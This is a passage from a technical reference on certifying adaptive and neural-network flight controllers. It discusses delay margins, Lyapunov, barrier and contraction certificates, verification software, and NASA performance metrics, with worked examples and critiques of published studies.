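The loop is stable only if ε is less than k/Γ, so the actuator's time constant may be up to 2 seconds for Γ = 1 but only 0.02 seconds for Γ = 100. The limit is harder to find for a nonlinear loop. The theory guarantees that a positive limit exists if the errors shrink exponentially, so Hodel and colleagues recommend that designers aim for exponential stability. An adaptive controller achieves it only if the aircraft moves enough for the weights to converge, which may not happen in steady flight.

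The gap metric covers model errors of any kind. It measures the distance between the designer's plant P and the real plant P₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version for linear plants with a single input and output, the distance is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P − P₁| / [√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |P₁|²)]

and the margin of a controller K is the smallest value of

|1 + PK| / [√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |K|²)]

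The controller stabilises every plant whose distance from P is less than this margin, provided the two plants meet a technical condition. For the pitch-rate loop, the margin is 0.45 at Γ = 1, 0.16 at Γ = 10 and 0.02 at Γ = 100. If the error in the plant is a delay, these margins guarantee stability for delays up to 0.56, 0.17 and 0.02 seconds respectively, which are close to the true limits. Hodel and colleagues note that theorists have extended many of these measures to nonlinear systems, but that the results tend to be conservative.

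Hodel and colleagues also proposed replacements for the gain and phase margins that do not require freezing the loop. Their gain margin compares the loop's largest amplification of signal energy with 1. Their phase margin, called a passivity margin, measures how much more energy the loop absorbs than it gives back. Neither measure establishes a margin for the pitch-rate loop, whether its phase margin is 76 degrees or 11. That loop integrates twice, so its amplification has no upper limit, and it lags by more than 90 degrees at every frequency, so it is not passive at any Γ.

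A third proposal, the departure index, measures how fast the tracking error is growing or shrinking over a moving window. The index would be +0.5 along the growing solution of Markus and Yamabe's system, where the frozen eigenvalues have a real part of −0.25. But it shows a problem only once the error has begun to grow, so it can provide a warning in flight but not evidence of a margin beforehand.

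Work from 2025 and 2026 continues to favour the delay margin. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), which proposes common measures for conventional and machine-learning controllers, recommends it because phase margin is hard to test in nonlinear systems, while adding delay to a loop's input is easy. Some textbooks require only a delay margin longer than one sampling period. The paper calls that too lenient for fast modern computers and suggests around 10 per cent of the rise time, the time the system takes to complete most of a commanded change.

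The suggested figure is lenient for fast loops, because their rise times are short. If the pitch-rate loop with Γ = 100 had to follow a sudden command, its rise time would be about 0.11 seconds, and the rule would require a delay margin of 0.011 seconds. The loop's delay margin is 0.02 seconds, so it passes even though its phase margin is 11 degrees and it oscillates heavily. A fixed requirement in seconds, based on the delays that the aircraft's computers and actuators could add, would be harder to meet by making the loop faster.

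*Adaptive Control and Mittag-Leffler Stability of Caputo Fractional Systems with State-Dependent Delays* (2026) derives a delay margin from a stability proof instead of a frequency plot. Its systems have memory, so that their rate of change depends on their past, and their delays vary with the state. The proof requires a certain matrix to be negative, and δ measures how far the matrix is from failing that test. The extra delay that the system can tolerate is at least

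Δτ = δ / [λ_max(Q) + τ^(α−1) λ_max(R)]

Here τ is the delay already allowed for, α describes the memory, and the λ terms are the largest eigenvalues of two matrices in the proof. The fraction divides the slack in the proof by the rate at which delay reduces it. The Lyapunov function for the pitch-rate controller did not provide this kind of information. The formula contains no adaptation gain, and the paper derives it before introducing its adaptive law, so a certifier would still need to know how much of the delay margin remains once the controller starts to learn.

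## What can be proved about a trained neural-network controller?

If engineers freeze a network's weights before it enters service, the controller's equations don't change, so whatever they prove about it before takeoff remains true in flight as long as the plant stays the same. But the network is still nonlinear, and gain and phase margins describe a nonlinear loop only near the operating point where engineers calculated them. A certifier therefore also needs metrics that cover large motions.

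### Good margins in a small region

Take a plant with one state that is unstable by itself, and a controller with a single neuron:

ẋ = x + u, with u = −2 tanh(x)

Designers often use the function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, for the nonlinear step in a network. Close to zero, tanh(x) almost equals x, so the controller behaves like a gain of 2 and the loop is 2/(s − 1). This loop has a crossover frequency of 1.73 rad/s, a phase margin of 60 degrees and a delay margin of 0.60 seconds. It stays stable if its gain rises by any amount or falls by less than half. It therefore meets the usual requirements of a 6 dB gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin.

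If the plant starts at x = 2, its own dynamics push the state outwards at a rate of 2, but the controller pushes it back at only 2 tanh(2) = 1.93, so x grows without limit. The two rates are equal at x = 1.915, so the state returns to zero only from starting points with |x| below 1.915, a set called the region of attraction.

The controller can also withstand only a limited steady disturbance d. Its action exceeds the plant's destabilizing term by 2 tanh(x) − x, which reaches its maximum of 0.533 at x = 0.881. If the plant is at rest when the disturbance arrives, the state settles at a new value when d is below 0.533 and diverges when d is above it.

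The margins measure neither the region of attraction nor the largest tolerable disturbance, and both can shrink quickly while the margins still look acceptable. If the actuator loses a quarter of its effect, the loop gain can still fall by another third before the loop becomes unstable near zero. But the region of attraction shrinks from 1.915 to 1.29, and the largest tolerable disturbance drops from 0.533 to 0.21.

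*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) proposes the size of the region of attraction as a stability metric, on the grounds that loops containing a network are normally stable only locally. This size is a length when there is one state, but with several states the region has a shape, and its volume depends on whether angles are measured in degrees or radians. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) studies a network that imitates a conventional controller and stabilises an unstable linear plant. One method of analysis allows any initial state at which the plant's output is at most 5.12, and another allows any initial state inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 32, where P is a matrix from the proof. The regions can't be ranked by comparing 5.12 with 32, because the first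 number limits the output and the second limits a quadratic function of the state. A certifier would do better to check whether the region contains every state that the mission could produce.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

In the one-neuron example, V = x² is a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change, 2x(x − 2 tanh x), is negative for every nonzero x between −1.915 and 1.915, so the proof establishes the whole region of attraction.

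With more states, a decreasing V is not enough. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states the standard theorem for a domain on which V decreases everywhere, and calls that domain the region of attraction. This is right only if the state cannot leave the domain. If the domain is a box, a trajectory can leave it even though V decreases everywhere inside, and nothing is known about V outside. The safe choice is a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some level ρ, with ρ small enough for the set to fit inside the box.

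Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let g(x) be the state one time step after x. For every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or

g(x) is in the box, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

The proof yields the level ρ, which sets the size of the region, and κ, the fraction by which V decreases at each step. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1 per cent of its initial value within 44 steps.

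Finding V used to be the hard part. Engineers wrote it by hand or, if the plant's equations were polynomials, used sum-of-squares optimisation. This method proves that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares, but Dawson and colleagues note that it scales poorly to plants with many states. The newer approach is to train V as another neural network, often together with the controller. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the network's structure makes V positive whatever its weights are, so the computer has fewer conditions to check.

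*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a plant with three state variables, in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air. The proof covers the largest sublevel set of V that fits in the chosen domain. V also decreases at many states outside that set, which the paper takes as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. It may be larger, but the decrease at those states doesn't prove it, because a trajectory starting at one of them could leave the area where V decreases.

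### Barriers, tubes and reachable sets

A certifier may care less about whether the aircraft returns to its target than about whether it stays out of a dangerous condition. A barrier function h is zero or negative on a safe set and positive outside. If

dh/dt ≤ −γh, for some positive γ

then h cannot rise through zero, and a state that starts in the set never leaves it. In the example, let the disturbance vary in any way between −0.4 and 0.4. Every interval from −c to c is then a set that the state never leaves, for c between 0.46 and 1.34. The smallest interval tells a certifier how far the disturbance can push a plant that starts near zero, and the largest tells how far out the plant may start.

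A barrier proof can show that a vehicle stays within a safe set, but not that it completes its task. Dawson and colleagues describe controllers that alter each command as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition while also steering toward a goal. Such a controller can deadlock in a state where every safe direction leads away from the goal, so the vehicle stops making progress even though the barrier proof still holds.

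For a vehicle that follows a planned path, engineers can use a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which any two neighbouring trajectories approach each other. The squared distance between neighbours is δxᵀM(x)δx, where δx is the small gap between them and M(x) is a matrix that may vary with the state. The proof gives a convergence rate, which engineers can use to calculate a tube around the planned path that the real path stays inside. In the example, with M = 1, the gap between neighbouring trajectories changes at a rate of 1 − 2/cosh²(x) times its size. For |x| up to 0.5, the gap shrinks at a rate of at least 0.57 times its size per second. A disturbance of at most 0.2 then gives a tube of 0.2/0.57 = 0.35 on either side of zero, though the largest error it can actually cause is 0.21. Beyond |x| = 0.881, neighbouring trajectories separate for a while even though both eventually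 return to zero, and a proof there needs an M that varies with x.

Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, work out what imperfect learning does to the tube. They start from an ideal controller that makes trajectories converge at a rate α, and a network that imitates it. The network's command may be wrong by ε₀ plus ε₁ times the distance from the planned path. Once the initial error has died away, the distance from the path is at most

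√χ (Lε₀ + d) / (α − Lε₁√χ)

Here d is the largest disturbance, L is how strongly the plant responds to an error in the command, and χ is the ratio between the largest and smallest scales of the metric. With α = 1, L = 1, χ = 4 and d = 0.2, a perfect imitation gives a tube of 0.4. Errors of ε₀ = 0.05 and ε₁ = 0.1 widen it to 0.63. Raising ε₁ to 0.4 widens it to 2.5, and at ε₁ = 0.5 the guarantee no longer holds.

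The result therefore depends heavily on ε₀ and ε₁, which nobody can read from the weights. Tsukamoto and colleagues write that the bound on the learning error can be "empirically guaranteed" because networks generalise well to cases resembling their training data. This evidence comes from tests, so the theorem's guarantee is no more reliable than those tests.

The width of the tube limits which missions the vehicle can attempt. Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, trained a controller to keep the tube narrow, particularly for position, and simulated a vertical take-off aircraft flying between obstacles. The planner found a path that kept the whole tube clear of the obstacles, and the aircraft reached the goal. The planner could find no such path with the wider tubes of an earlier neural method.

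Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. If that set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for that time. The exact set generally can't be computed for a network controlling a nonlinear plant, so the software computes a larger one. The result is a clearance from the unsafe states and the duration for which it holds, and it doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

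### Replacing the network with an inequality

Some proofs never examine the network's weights in detail. They replace each neuron with an inequality that it is known to satisfy. For |x| up to some limit r, the curve w = tanh(x) lies between the line w = x and the flatter line w = ax, where a = tanh(r)/r. So

(w − ax)(x − w) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic constraint. Engineers then prove stability for every function that satisfies it, whether or not any network could produce that function. In the example, the plant ẋ = x − 2w is stable for all such functions if 2a > 1, which again gives r < 1.915.

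Nothing is lost in this case because there is only one neuron. With hundreds of neurons, the proof must cover every combination of functions that the constraints allow, though a real network produces only one. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) acknowledges that the constraints make its results conservative.

Quadratic constraints can describe uncertainty in the plant as well as the neural network. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) combines both sets of constraints in a single matrix condition. If the condition holds, the controller has a proven disk margin, meaning the loop tolerates simultaneous changes in gain and phase up to a stated size. The disk margin is the closest equivalent to the classical margins, and certifiers already know how to interpret it. If the condition fails, the controller may still have the margin. *Learning Neural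 Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses quadratic constraints only for the uncertainty and checks the network with a verifier that uses its actual weights.

### How software checks a certificate

Training adjusts V or h until it satisfies the conditions at many sampled states. The function may still violate them between samples, so verification software has to check the whole region.

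In the one-neuron example, V decreases wherever F(x) = 2 tanh(x) − x is positive, so the software must prove that F is positive for every x from 0.1 to 1.8. The crudest way is to bound each term separately. The smallest value of 2 tanh(x) is 0.2 and the largest value of x is 1.8, so F is at least −1.6, which doesn't show that F is positive. The bound is poor because it uses x = 0.1 in one term and x = 1.8 in the other. Splitting the range into pieces reduces this mismatch. For example, on the piece from 0.75 to 1.26, 2 tanh(x) is at least 1.27 and x is at most 1.26, so F is positive. Six well-chosen pieces are enough to prove this for the whole range.

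A better way is to bound tanh from below by a straight line, which keeps the connection between the two terms. For positive x, tanh lies above the chord that joins its values at the ends of the range. F therefore lies above a line that runs from 0.099 at x = 0.1 to 0.094 at x = 1.8, which completes the proof for the whole range in one step.

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies this idea to large functions. Li and colleagues first combine the plant, the controller and the certificate into a single function F made of elementary operations. The software then proceeds as follows:

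1. It searches for a state that violates the condition, by moving many candidate states in the direction that makes F worse. One violation ends the check.
2. If it finds none, it encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and works back from the output to the input. This gives a linear lower bound on F over the whole box, at about the cost of one training step.
3. If the lowest value of that bound is not positive, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts.

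Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and discards each part once it is proved. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The software reports that the condition is verified, falsified or unknown. "Unknown" usually means that the run reached its time limit, which is six minutes by default. A certifier should not count an unknown result against the controller, because a longer run or a better certificate might succeed.

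The target needs separate treatment. F is zero there, so a bound with any slack fails nearby. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues prove only that the state enters a small set around the target and stays there. The work on the levitated ball goes further by using dReal, an older solver for nonlinear inequalities, everywhere except close to the target, and checking the linear approximation there. All the eigenvalues of that approximation have real parts of −7.48 or less, so the ball is also stable in the region that dReal did not cover.

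Bound propagation is replacing those older solvers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that bound propagation outperforms them and can verify significantly larger networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds bounds on the second and third derivatives, and reports that verification is substantially faster than with cruder bounds or ordinary processors. It tested the method on six simulated systems with disturbances.

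*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids approximation. Its networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each network is made of flat pieces. The software lists every piece, more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and checks the conditions on each. It proved the stability of some systems on which other verifiers failed.

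Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Because the bounds in α,β-CROWN vary smoothly with the weights, a training program can improve the bounds directly instead of only correcting violations. Li and colleagues report that a two-dimensional quadrotor model trained this way took a fifth of the time to verify.

### Why the proofs stop at small systems

Most of the speeds in these papers are ratios, and a certifier can't tell from a ratio how large an aircraft model the method can handle. The number of pieces multiplies with each added state, just as the number of simulation runs does with each uncertain parameter. At six pieces per state, as in the crude version of the example, a plant with twelve states needs over two billion pieces. A rigid aircraft model usually has twelve states (position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates), and modeling actuators or a flexing wing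 adds more. Better bounds and careful splitting reduce the number of pieces, but it still multiplies with each added state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* states that verification can eventually become intractable as the state dimension grows.

Yarbrough and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that verifying a Lyapunov function made of flat pieces is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can rule out all violations in manageable time for every large problem. Some controllers may still be easy to verify, which is why training for verification helps.

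Larger systems do appear in the literature, with weaker evidence behind them:

| Source | Plant | States | Result | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* | Levitated iron ball | 3 | Region of attraction | Solver, over the whole region |
| Sharma and colleagues | Aircraft, quadrotor and robot arm | 4 to 10 | Tube around any planned path | Random samples, with some violations |
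| Sharma and colleagues | Ten-link rope | 22 | Tube around any planned path | As above, with a plant model learned from demonstrations |
| Song and colleagues | Quadrotor with an adaptive controller | 18 | Reachable heights over time | Simulations, with a probabilistic guarantee |

Over 100 simulated trajectories for each of four plants, the tracking errors stayed well inside the tubes of Sharma and colleagues. The paper describes the tubes as guaranteed, but the conditions behind the guarantee were tested only at sampled points, and some points violated them. (The count of violations covers four conditions, only two of which the guarantee depends on.) Sharma and colleagues describe how to extend the check to every state, using a grid and a limit on how fast the conditions can change between grid points, but warn that this could be very conservative. The grid would also be very large. The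 conditions depend on the actual state, the planned state, the planned command and the disturbance, so the ten-state quadrotor needs a grid in more than twenty dimensions. The tube widths are therefore estimates supported by simulation, and a certifier should not treat them as proven bounds.

Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library*, analyze a system with 18 states by treating the simulator as a black box. Their software runs simulations, estimates how sensitive the trajectories are to their starting points, and widens each trajectory accordingly. The estimate is correct only with a stated probability, so the method does not provide the certainty of a proof. The quadrotor's mass varied within known limits, and they judged its height control reasonably good with delays of up to 60 milliseconds. Their controller was adaptive, so the method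 does not require frozen weights.

Headline numbers can also overstate how well certification scales. Dawson and colleagues cite provably safe control of more than 1,000 agents, but that control is decentralised, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many states one certificate can cover.

### What the proofs assume

All these proofs concern a set of equations, which may not describe the aircraft accurately. Suppose the real plant in the example is ẋ = 1.2x + u, which is 20 per cent more unstable than the model. The true region of attraction then extends only to 1.51 instead of 1.915. The proof is still correct for the model, but the real plant diverges from a start at x = 1.7, well inside the certified region.

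The usual remedy is to prove the property for a whole family of plants or disturbances. Li and colleagues allow the disturbance to add up to ν to V at each step, while the controller removes a share κ of it. V can then never exceed ρ, provided that

ν/κ ≤ ρ

With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, the certified level ρ must be at least 0.5. This form of the certificate includes a stated tolerance that a certifier can compare with the weather and errors in the model. Someone must still supply ν, normally from flight data or wind-tunnel tests.

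Many proofs also assume that the controller measures the whole state exactly and at regular intervals. Dawson and colleagues mostly treat the state as fully known, an assumption that fails when the state is estimated from a camera. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* notes that few results give a region of attraction when the sensor samples at uneven intervals.

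Conservatism makes it hard to compare controllers by the size of their certified regions. A certified region is the part of the true region that the certificate covers, so its size depends on the quality of V as well as on the controller. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* enlarges its certified regions after training without retraining anything, so the metric improves even though the controller is the same. If one manufacturer certifies a region twice as large as another's, it may have a better controller or only a better certificate. The metric works better as a pass/fail test of whether the certified region covers the states the mission needs.

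### Certificates fitted to recorded flights

In the work on the levitated ball, equations derived from recorded measurements replace the physical equations. The solver checks the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region, including states that the ball never visited during the recording. It remains uncertain whether the derived equations are accurate throughout that region.

Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, fits a Lyapunov function to the recording itself. The method needs no model of the aircraft and no access to its control software, which would make it attractive to a certifier faced with a proprietary controller. Shen applied it to the public altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence in 2024. A neural network looked for a function V of the altitude error e and its rate of change ė.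 For a stretch of normal flight it found

V = 0.2425e² − 0.0268eė + 0.4804ė², with V̇ ≤ 4.8871

Shen concludes from this that the aircraft was stable during that period. Training diverged for the stretch containing the sudden loss of altitude and produced no certificate.

The condition V̇ ≤ ε is much weaker than input-to-state stability, the definition Shen starts from, which requires V to fall whenever the error is large compared with the disturbance. The simplified condition drops that requirement, so it allows V to rise at a rate of 4.8871 forever and the altitude error to grow with it. Shen also chooses ε after collecting the samples, as the smallest value that all of them satisfy. Any finite recording has a largest value of V̇, so every V passes with some ε, whether or not the aircraft is stable.

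ε also does not measure how stable the flight was. Doubling V doubles ε without any change to the aircraft. In Shen's results, ε was 2.3547 for the data up to the onset of the incident, less than half its value for normal flight.

Shen resampled the altitude record at 30-second intervals before calculating rates of change. Data at that spacing cannot show oscillations with periods shorter than a minute, including many of the fast instabilities that concern control engineers. The spacing also weakens the claim that certification failed within 60 seconds of the descent becoming abnormal, since 60 seconds is only two sampling intervals. Shen acknowledges that failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the aircraft was unstable.

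A recording covers one path through the states, in one set of conditions. A second paper, *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025), describes the method as identifying whether the system is stable "under the given trajectory". Even with a stricter condition than V̇ ≤ ε, such a certificate would cover only the recorded flight. Extending it to later flights would require a model, or at least a proven limit on how differently the aircraft can behave at states that the recording missed.

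## Which numbers describe how well the controller performs?

A certifier can't judge how well a damaged aircraft flies from a proof that it stays under control. In *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control* (2009), Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center proposed twelve metrics, M1 to M12, for adaptive controllers. They wanted numbers that engineers could calculate from easily measured signals, whatever the adaptive law. A Lyapunov function doesn't qualify because it depends on the errors in the learned parameters, which no sensor measures. Five of the twelve, M4 to M7 and M10, compare the aircraft's motion or its actuator commands with those of a reference model, whose response is linear and already meets the usual flight control requirements.

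### The twelve metrics

M1 and M2 are the ordinary gain and phase margins, calculated with the adaptation switched off or after the learned parameters have settled. Stepanyan and colleagues also derive a gain margin for the loop while it is learning, and show that it is at least as large as the reference model's. They warn that this margin differs in meaning from the usual one, because changing the loop gain has the same effect as changing the adaptation gain Γ.

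M3 is the time-delay margin. No established method calculates it for every adaptive law, so the engineer finds it in simulation by adding delay until one of the aircraft's states exceeds a chosen threshold, such as twice its peak without the delay.

M4 and M5 measure how far the aircraft's state x departs from the state x_m of the reference model. In normalised form they are

M4 = max‖x − x_m‖ / max‖x_m‖

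M5 = √(∫‖x − x_m‖² dt) / √(∫‖x_m‖² dt)

The bars denote the length of a vector, and both metrics cover the period from the moment of damage to the end of the test. M4 measures the peak error and M5 measures the accumulated error, so they can rank two controllers in opposite orders. For example, an error of 0.5 that lasts 0.1 seconds has a higher peak than an error of 0.1 that lasts 20 seconds, but its accumulated value before normalisation is only 0.16, compared with 0.45 for the longer error.

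M6 and M7 use the same two formulas to compare the adaptive controller's actuator commands with those of an ideal controller designed for the damaged aircraft. A high M6 indicates that an actuator may reach the end of its travel, and a high M7 indicates that the controller is overworking it. Either condition makes the pilot's corrections more likely to add to an oscillation.

The next three metrics deal with cross-coupling, in which a command about one axis moves the aircraft about another. An aircraft with half a wing missing may roll when the pilot only wants to raise the nose. M8 is

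M8 = √(∫ δ_e²(p² + r²) dt)

where δ_e is the deflection of the elevator, which controls pitch, and p and r are the roll and yaw rates. M9 does the reverse, multiplying the pitch rate by the deflections of the ailerons and rudder. M10 uses the errors in all three rates relative to the reference model, with q for pitch:

M10 = √(∫ (p_e q_e + p_e r_e + q_e r_e)² dt)

M11 and M12 are the largest vertical and sideways load factors, which measure acceleration. Stepanyan and colleagues include them because a fast-acting controller can overload the airframe. They give no formula for handling qualities and leave test pilots to assess them.

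### One damaged wing

The test used a simulated transport aircraft flying level at 15,000 feet and Mach 0.6 when it lost the outer 26 per cent of its left wing. The simulation began with the aircraft rolling at 0.4 rad/s and already banked 15 degrees. The controller had 20 seconds to recover level flight. The aircraft then turned for 20 seconds at a bank angle of 15 degrees, flew level for 10 and descended for 20. Stepanyan and colleagues calculated only M3 to M8, for two values of Γ, with and without an extra delay of 0.07 seconds:

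| Added delay | Γ | M3, delay margin | M4, peak tracking error | M5, accumulated tracking error | M6, peak control error | M7, accumulated control error | M8, cross-coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.199 s | 0.376 | 0.579 | 0.299 | 0.386 | 0.0140 |
| None | 200 | 0.090 s | 0.435 | 0.584 | 0.443 | 0.523 | 0.0127 |
| 0.07 s | 50 | 0.129 s | 0.463 | 0.708 | 0.275 | 0.370 | 0.0164 |
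| 0.07 s | 200 | 0.020 s | 0.490 | 0.528 | 0.460 | 0.518 | 0.0133 |

Raising Γ from 50 to 200 cut the delay margin by more than half, as expected from theory, and increased the peak control error by 48 per cent. The peak tracking error also rose, from 0.376 to 0.435. Faster learning should reduce the tracking error, which is why designers normally accept the smaller margin and larger control error. Stepanyan and colleagues suspect the starting conditions. The learned parameters were all zero when the wing broke, so the largest error occurred before the controller had learned much. They leave the best way to choose the starting values to further work.

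In the runs with added delay, M3 is the earlier margin minus 0.07 seconds, so it provides no new evidence. M5 is more concerning because its lowest value in the test, 0.528, came from the run that was only 0.020 seconds from instability. A certifier who judged the aircraft by M5 alone would choose the most dangerous of the four runs. Stepanyan and colleagues summarise the delay as worsening the tracking and improving the control signal, but with Γ at 200 the accumulated tracking error fell and the peak control error rose.

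Two more runs added measurement noise, which changed no metric by more than 2 per cent. The paper suggests that adaptation may have compensated for the noise. It doesn't state how strong the noise was, though, so a certifier can't tell from this result how much noise the controller tolerates.

This case shows that a larger Γ doesn't always reduce the peak tracking error, and that a good M5 doesn't guarantee a safe delay margin. It can't show how often these exceptions occur, because it covers only one of the 22 kinds of wing and tail damage the paper lists, flown along one scripted path from one set of starting conditions. Two values of Γ also don't show how the peak error changes between them, so the lowest peak error might occur at 50, at 100 or at 20.

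### What the definitions leave open

The analyst chooses the threshold for M3 and the length of the simulation, and both affect the result. The bank-angle autopilot from the start of this reference, with a gain of 3, has an exact delay margin of 0.42 seconds. If the added delay is 0.01 seconds longer than that, a gust that tips the aircraft starts an oscillation that grows by only 2.6 per cent a second and takes about 25 seconds to reach twice the original tilt. A simulation that stops after 10 seconds would miss this growth and give a delay margin of about 0.45 seconds. Stepanyan and colleagues recommend using the same time step for every controller being compared. The threshold, manoeuvre and duration should also be the same.

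A more serious problem is that x_m and the ideal commands come from a reference model simulated with the exact aerodynamics and mass of the damaged aircraft, although the paper describes the metrics as independent of any model and suitable for use in flight. Engineers know these properties in a test because they removed the wing tip themselves, but nobody would know them after a real accident. M4 to M7 and M10 therefore suit design studies, while M8, M9, M11 and M12 use only signals that the aircraft can measure.

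Normalisation also makes the scores depend on the script. If the damage causes a peak error of 0.15 rad/s and the fastest rotation in the reference flight is 0.4 rad/s, M4 is 0.375. Adding a sharper manoeuvre at 0.8 rad/s, which the aircraft follows perfectly, lowers M4 to 0.19 even though the controller handles the damage no better.

An adaptive controller's results for one size of command don't apply to another. If a pilot doubles the command to a linear system, the response and the error both double, and M4 to M7 stay the same. But in the standard adaptive law, each learned gain changes at a rate proportional to Γ times the state times the error, so doubling the state and the error makes the gain change four times as fast. For a linear aircraft, doubling the command and the initial upset therefore produces exactly twice the response that the original command and upset would produce with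 four times the Γ.

If the damaged aircraft in the wing test behaved roughly linearly, doubling the upset and the turn with Γ kept at 50 would therefore have had about the same effect as raising Γ to 200, reducing the delay margin from 0.199 seconds to somewhere near 0.090. So M3 is incomplete unless the certifier also knows the largest manoeuvre it covers.

Some of the formulas don't measure what they are meant to measure. Stepanyan and colleagues intend M5 to detect oscillations, including fast ones that could overload the structure. But over many cycles, an oscillation of a given size adds the same amount to M5 whether it is slow or fast, and a constant error can add just as much. M8 can rise without any coupling. If δ_e includes the steady deflection that keeps the aircraft in trim, say 0.05 radians, an intentional roll at 0.3 rad/s for one second gives an M8 of 0.015, which is about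 the value in the wing test. The products in M10 can cancel. With errors of 1 in roll, 1 in pitch and −0.5 in yaw, the sum inside the brackets is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so M10 indicates no coupling even though there are errors on all three axes.

The paper also sets no pass mark for M4 to M10. Engineers know the load that an airframe can bear and can estimate the delay that a computer might add, so M3, M11 and M12 have natural limits. There is no comparable limit for judging whether a peak tracking error of 0.376 is acceptable. Stepanyan and colleagues call the set of metrics preliminary and invite other researchers to improve it.

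### Seven controllers under one requirement

*Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, by Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues at Ames, has two of the same authors and uses the metrics to compare seven variants of model-reference adaptive control on the same simulated transport. The variants included an L1 controller, the version that recalculates Γ from an estimated phase margin, and the hybrid that also estimates the aircraft's dynamics. All seven were added to the same non-adaptive controller and used the same measured signals.

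The non-adaptive controller uses dynamic inversion. It contains a model of the aircraft and calculates which control deflections should produce the desired rotation. Such a controller performs unrealistically well if its model is a copy of the simulation. Campbell and colleagues therefore built the simulation from wind-tunnel data and the controller's model from a separate aerodynamic calculation, so that the two differed about as much as a real aircraft and its model would.

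They then tuned each controller by hand, using one set of tuning parameters for all flight conditions. Each controller had to tolerate a delay of 0.05 seconds, a figure based on their experience with flight-test hardware. Within that limit, they mostly raised the adaptation gain as far as they could to reduce M5.

With the tuning fixed, they varied the delay, speed and altitude, removed or scaled parts of the internal model, and mixed some of the roll command into the pitch command. Most of the adaptive controllers tracked better than the non-adaptive one, and many performed about equally well. The controllers differed most when the roll command was mixed into the pitch command.

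Campbell and colleagues conclude that comparing adaptive controllers at the same gain is uninformative, because the same gain has different effects in different adaptive laws. Engineers should tune each controller to the same requirement and then compare performance. This is a sounder use of the metrics than adding them into a total, because good tracking can't compensate for a dangerously small delay margin.

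Their results depend almost entirely on M5, which they chose because it was the easiest to implement and evaluate. They tuned the controllers to lower M5 and then ranked them by M5, so some of the similarity may come from the tuning. Even in the cross-coupling test, they applied M5 separately to roll and pitch instead of relying on M8 to M10. M5 may also be unfair to the L1 controller, since it measures distance from the reference model and an L1 controller follows its own predictor. They also set the delay requirement using the undamaged aircraft, but damage can change how much delay a controller tolerates. They planned a follow-up study with eight test pilots.

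### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Some new electric aircraft take off vertically on their propellers and then tilt their wings or rotors to cruise like an aeroplane. During this transition, the sources of lift change every few seconds. In *Candidate Performance Metrics for Generalized Control for Autonomous Flight*, a 2023 talk from NASA's Langley Research Center, Gregory, Acheson and colleagues point out that existing military standards assess linear behaviour around one steady condition at a time, usually one control loop at a time. They argue that for a tilt-wing aircraft, completing the whole transition safely matters more than stability at an arbitrary point in it.

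An aircraft takes about 10 seconds to slow from 23 to 13 metres per second at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. If the loop is slightly unstable throughout, so that errors grow at a rate of 0.1 per second, they reach 2.7 times their original size by the end, which the pilot might not notice. At a rate of 1 per second, they grow 22,000-fold. The aircraft fails a point-by-point check in both cases, but only in the second is it certain to crash if it attempts the manoeuvre.

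Gregory and colleagues therefore want some metrics tied to specific trajectories or classes of trajectory. Robustness then depends on how close the aircraft stays to its planned path, and the planner must produce only paths the aircraft can fly. In another talk, *Adaptive Optimization for System Performance* (2023), Gregory, Acheson and colleagues propose combining L1 control with guaranteed tubes around the planned path. The tube narrows as the controller learns a better model, so its width measures performance for that trajectory.

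They also recommend adding the structured singular value, μ, to the usual margins. An aircraft has many uncertain quantities, such as its centre of gravity and the strength of each propeller. Older methods replace them all with one large uncertainty at a single place in the loop, which includes many combinations that could never occur. With μ, each uncertainty stays where it arises:

1/μ(M) = the smallest size of Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0

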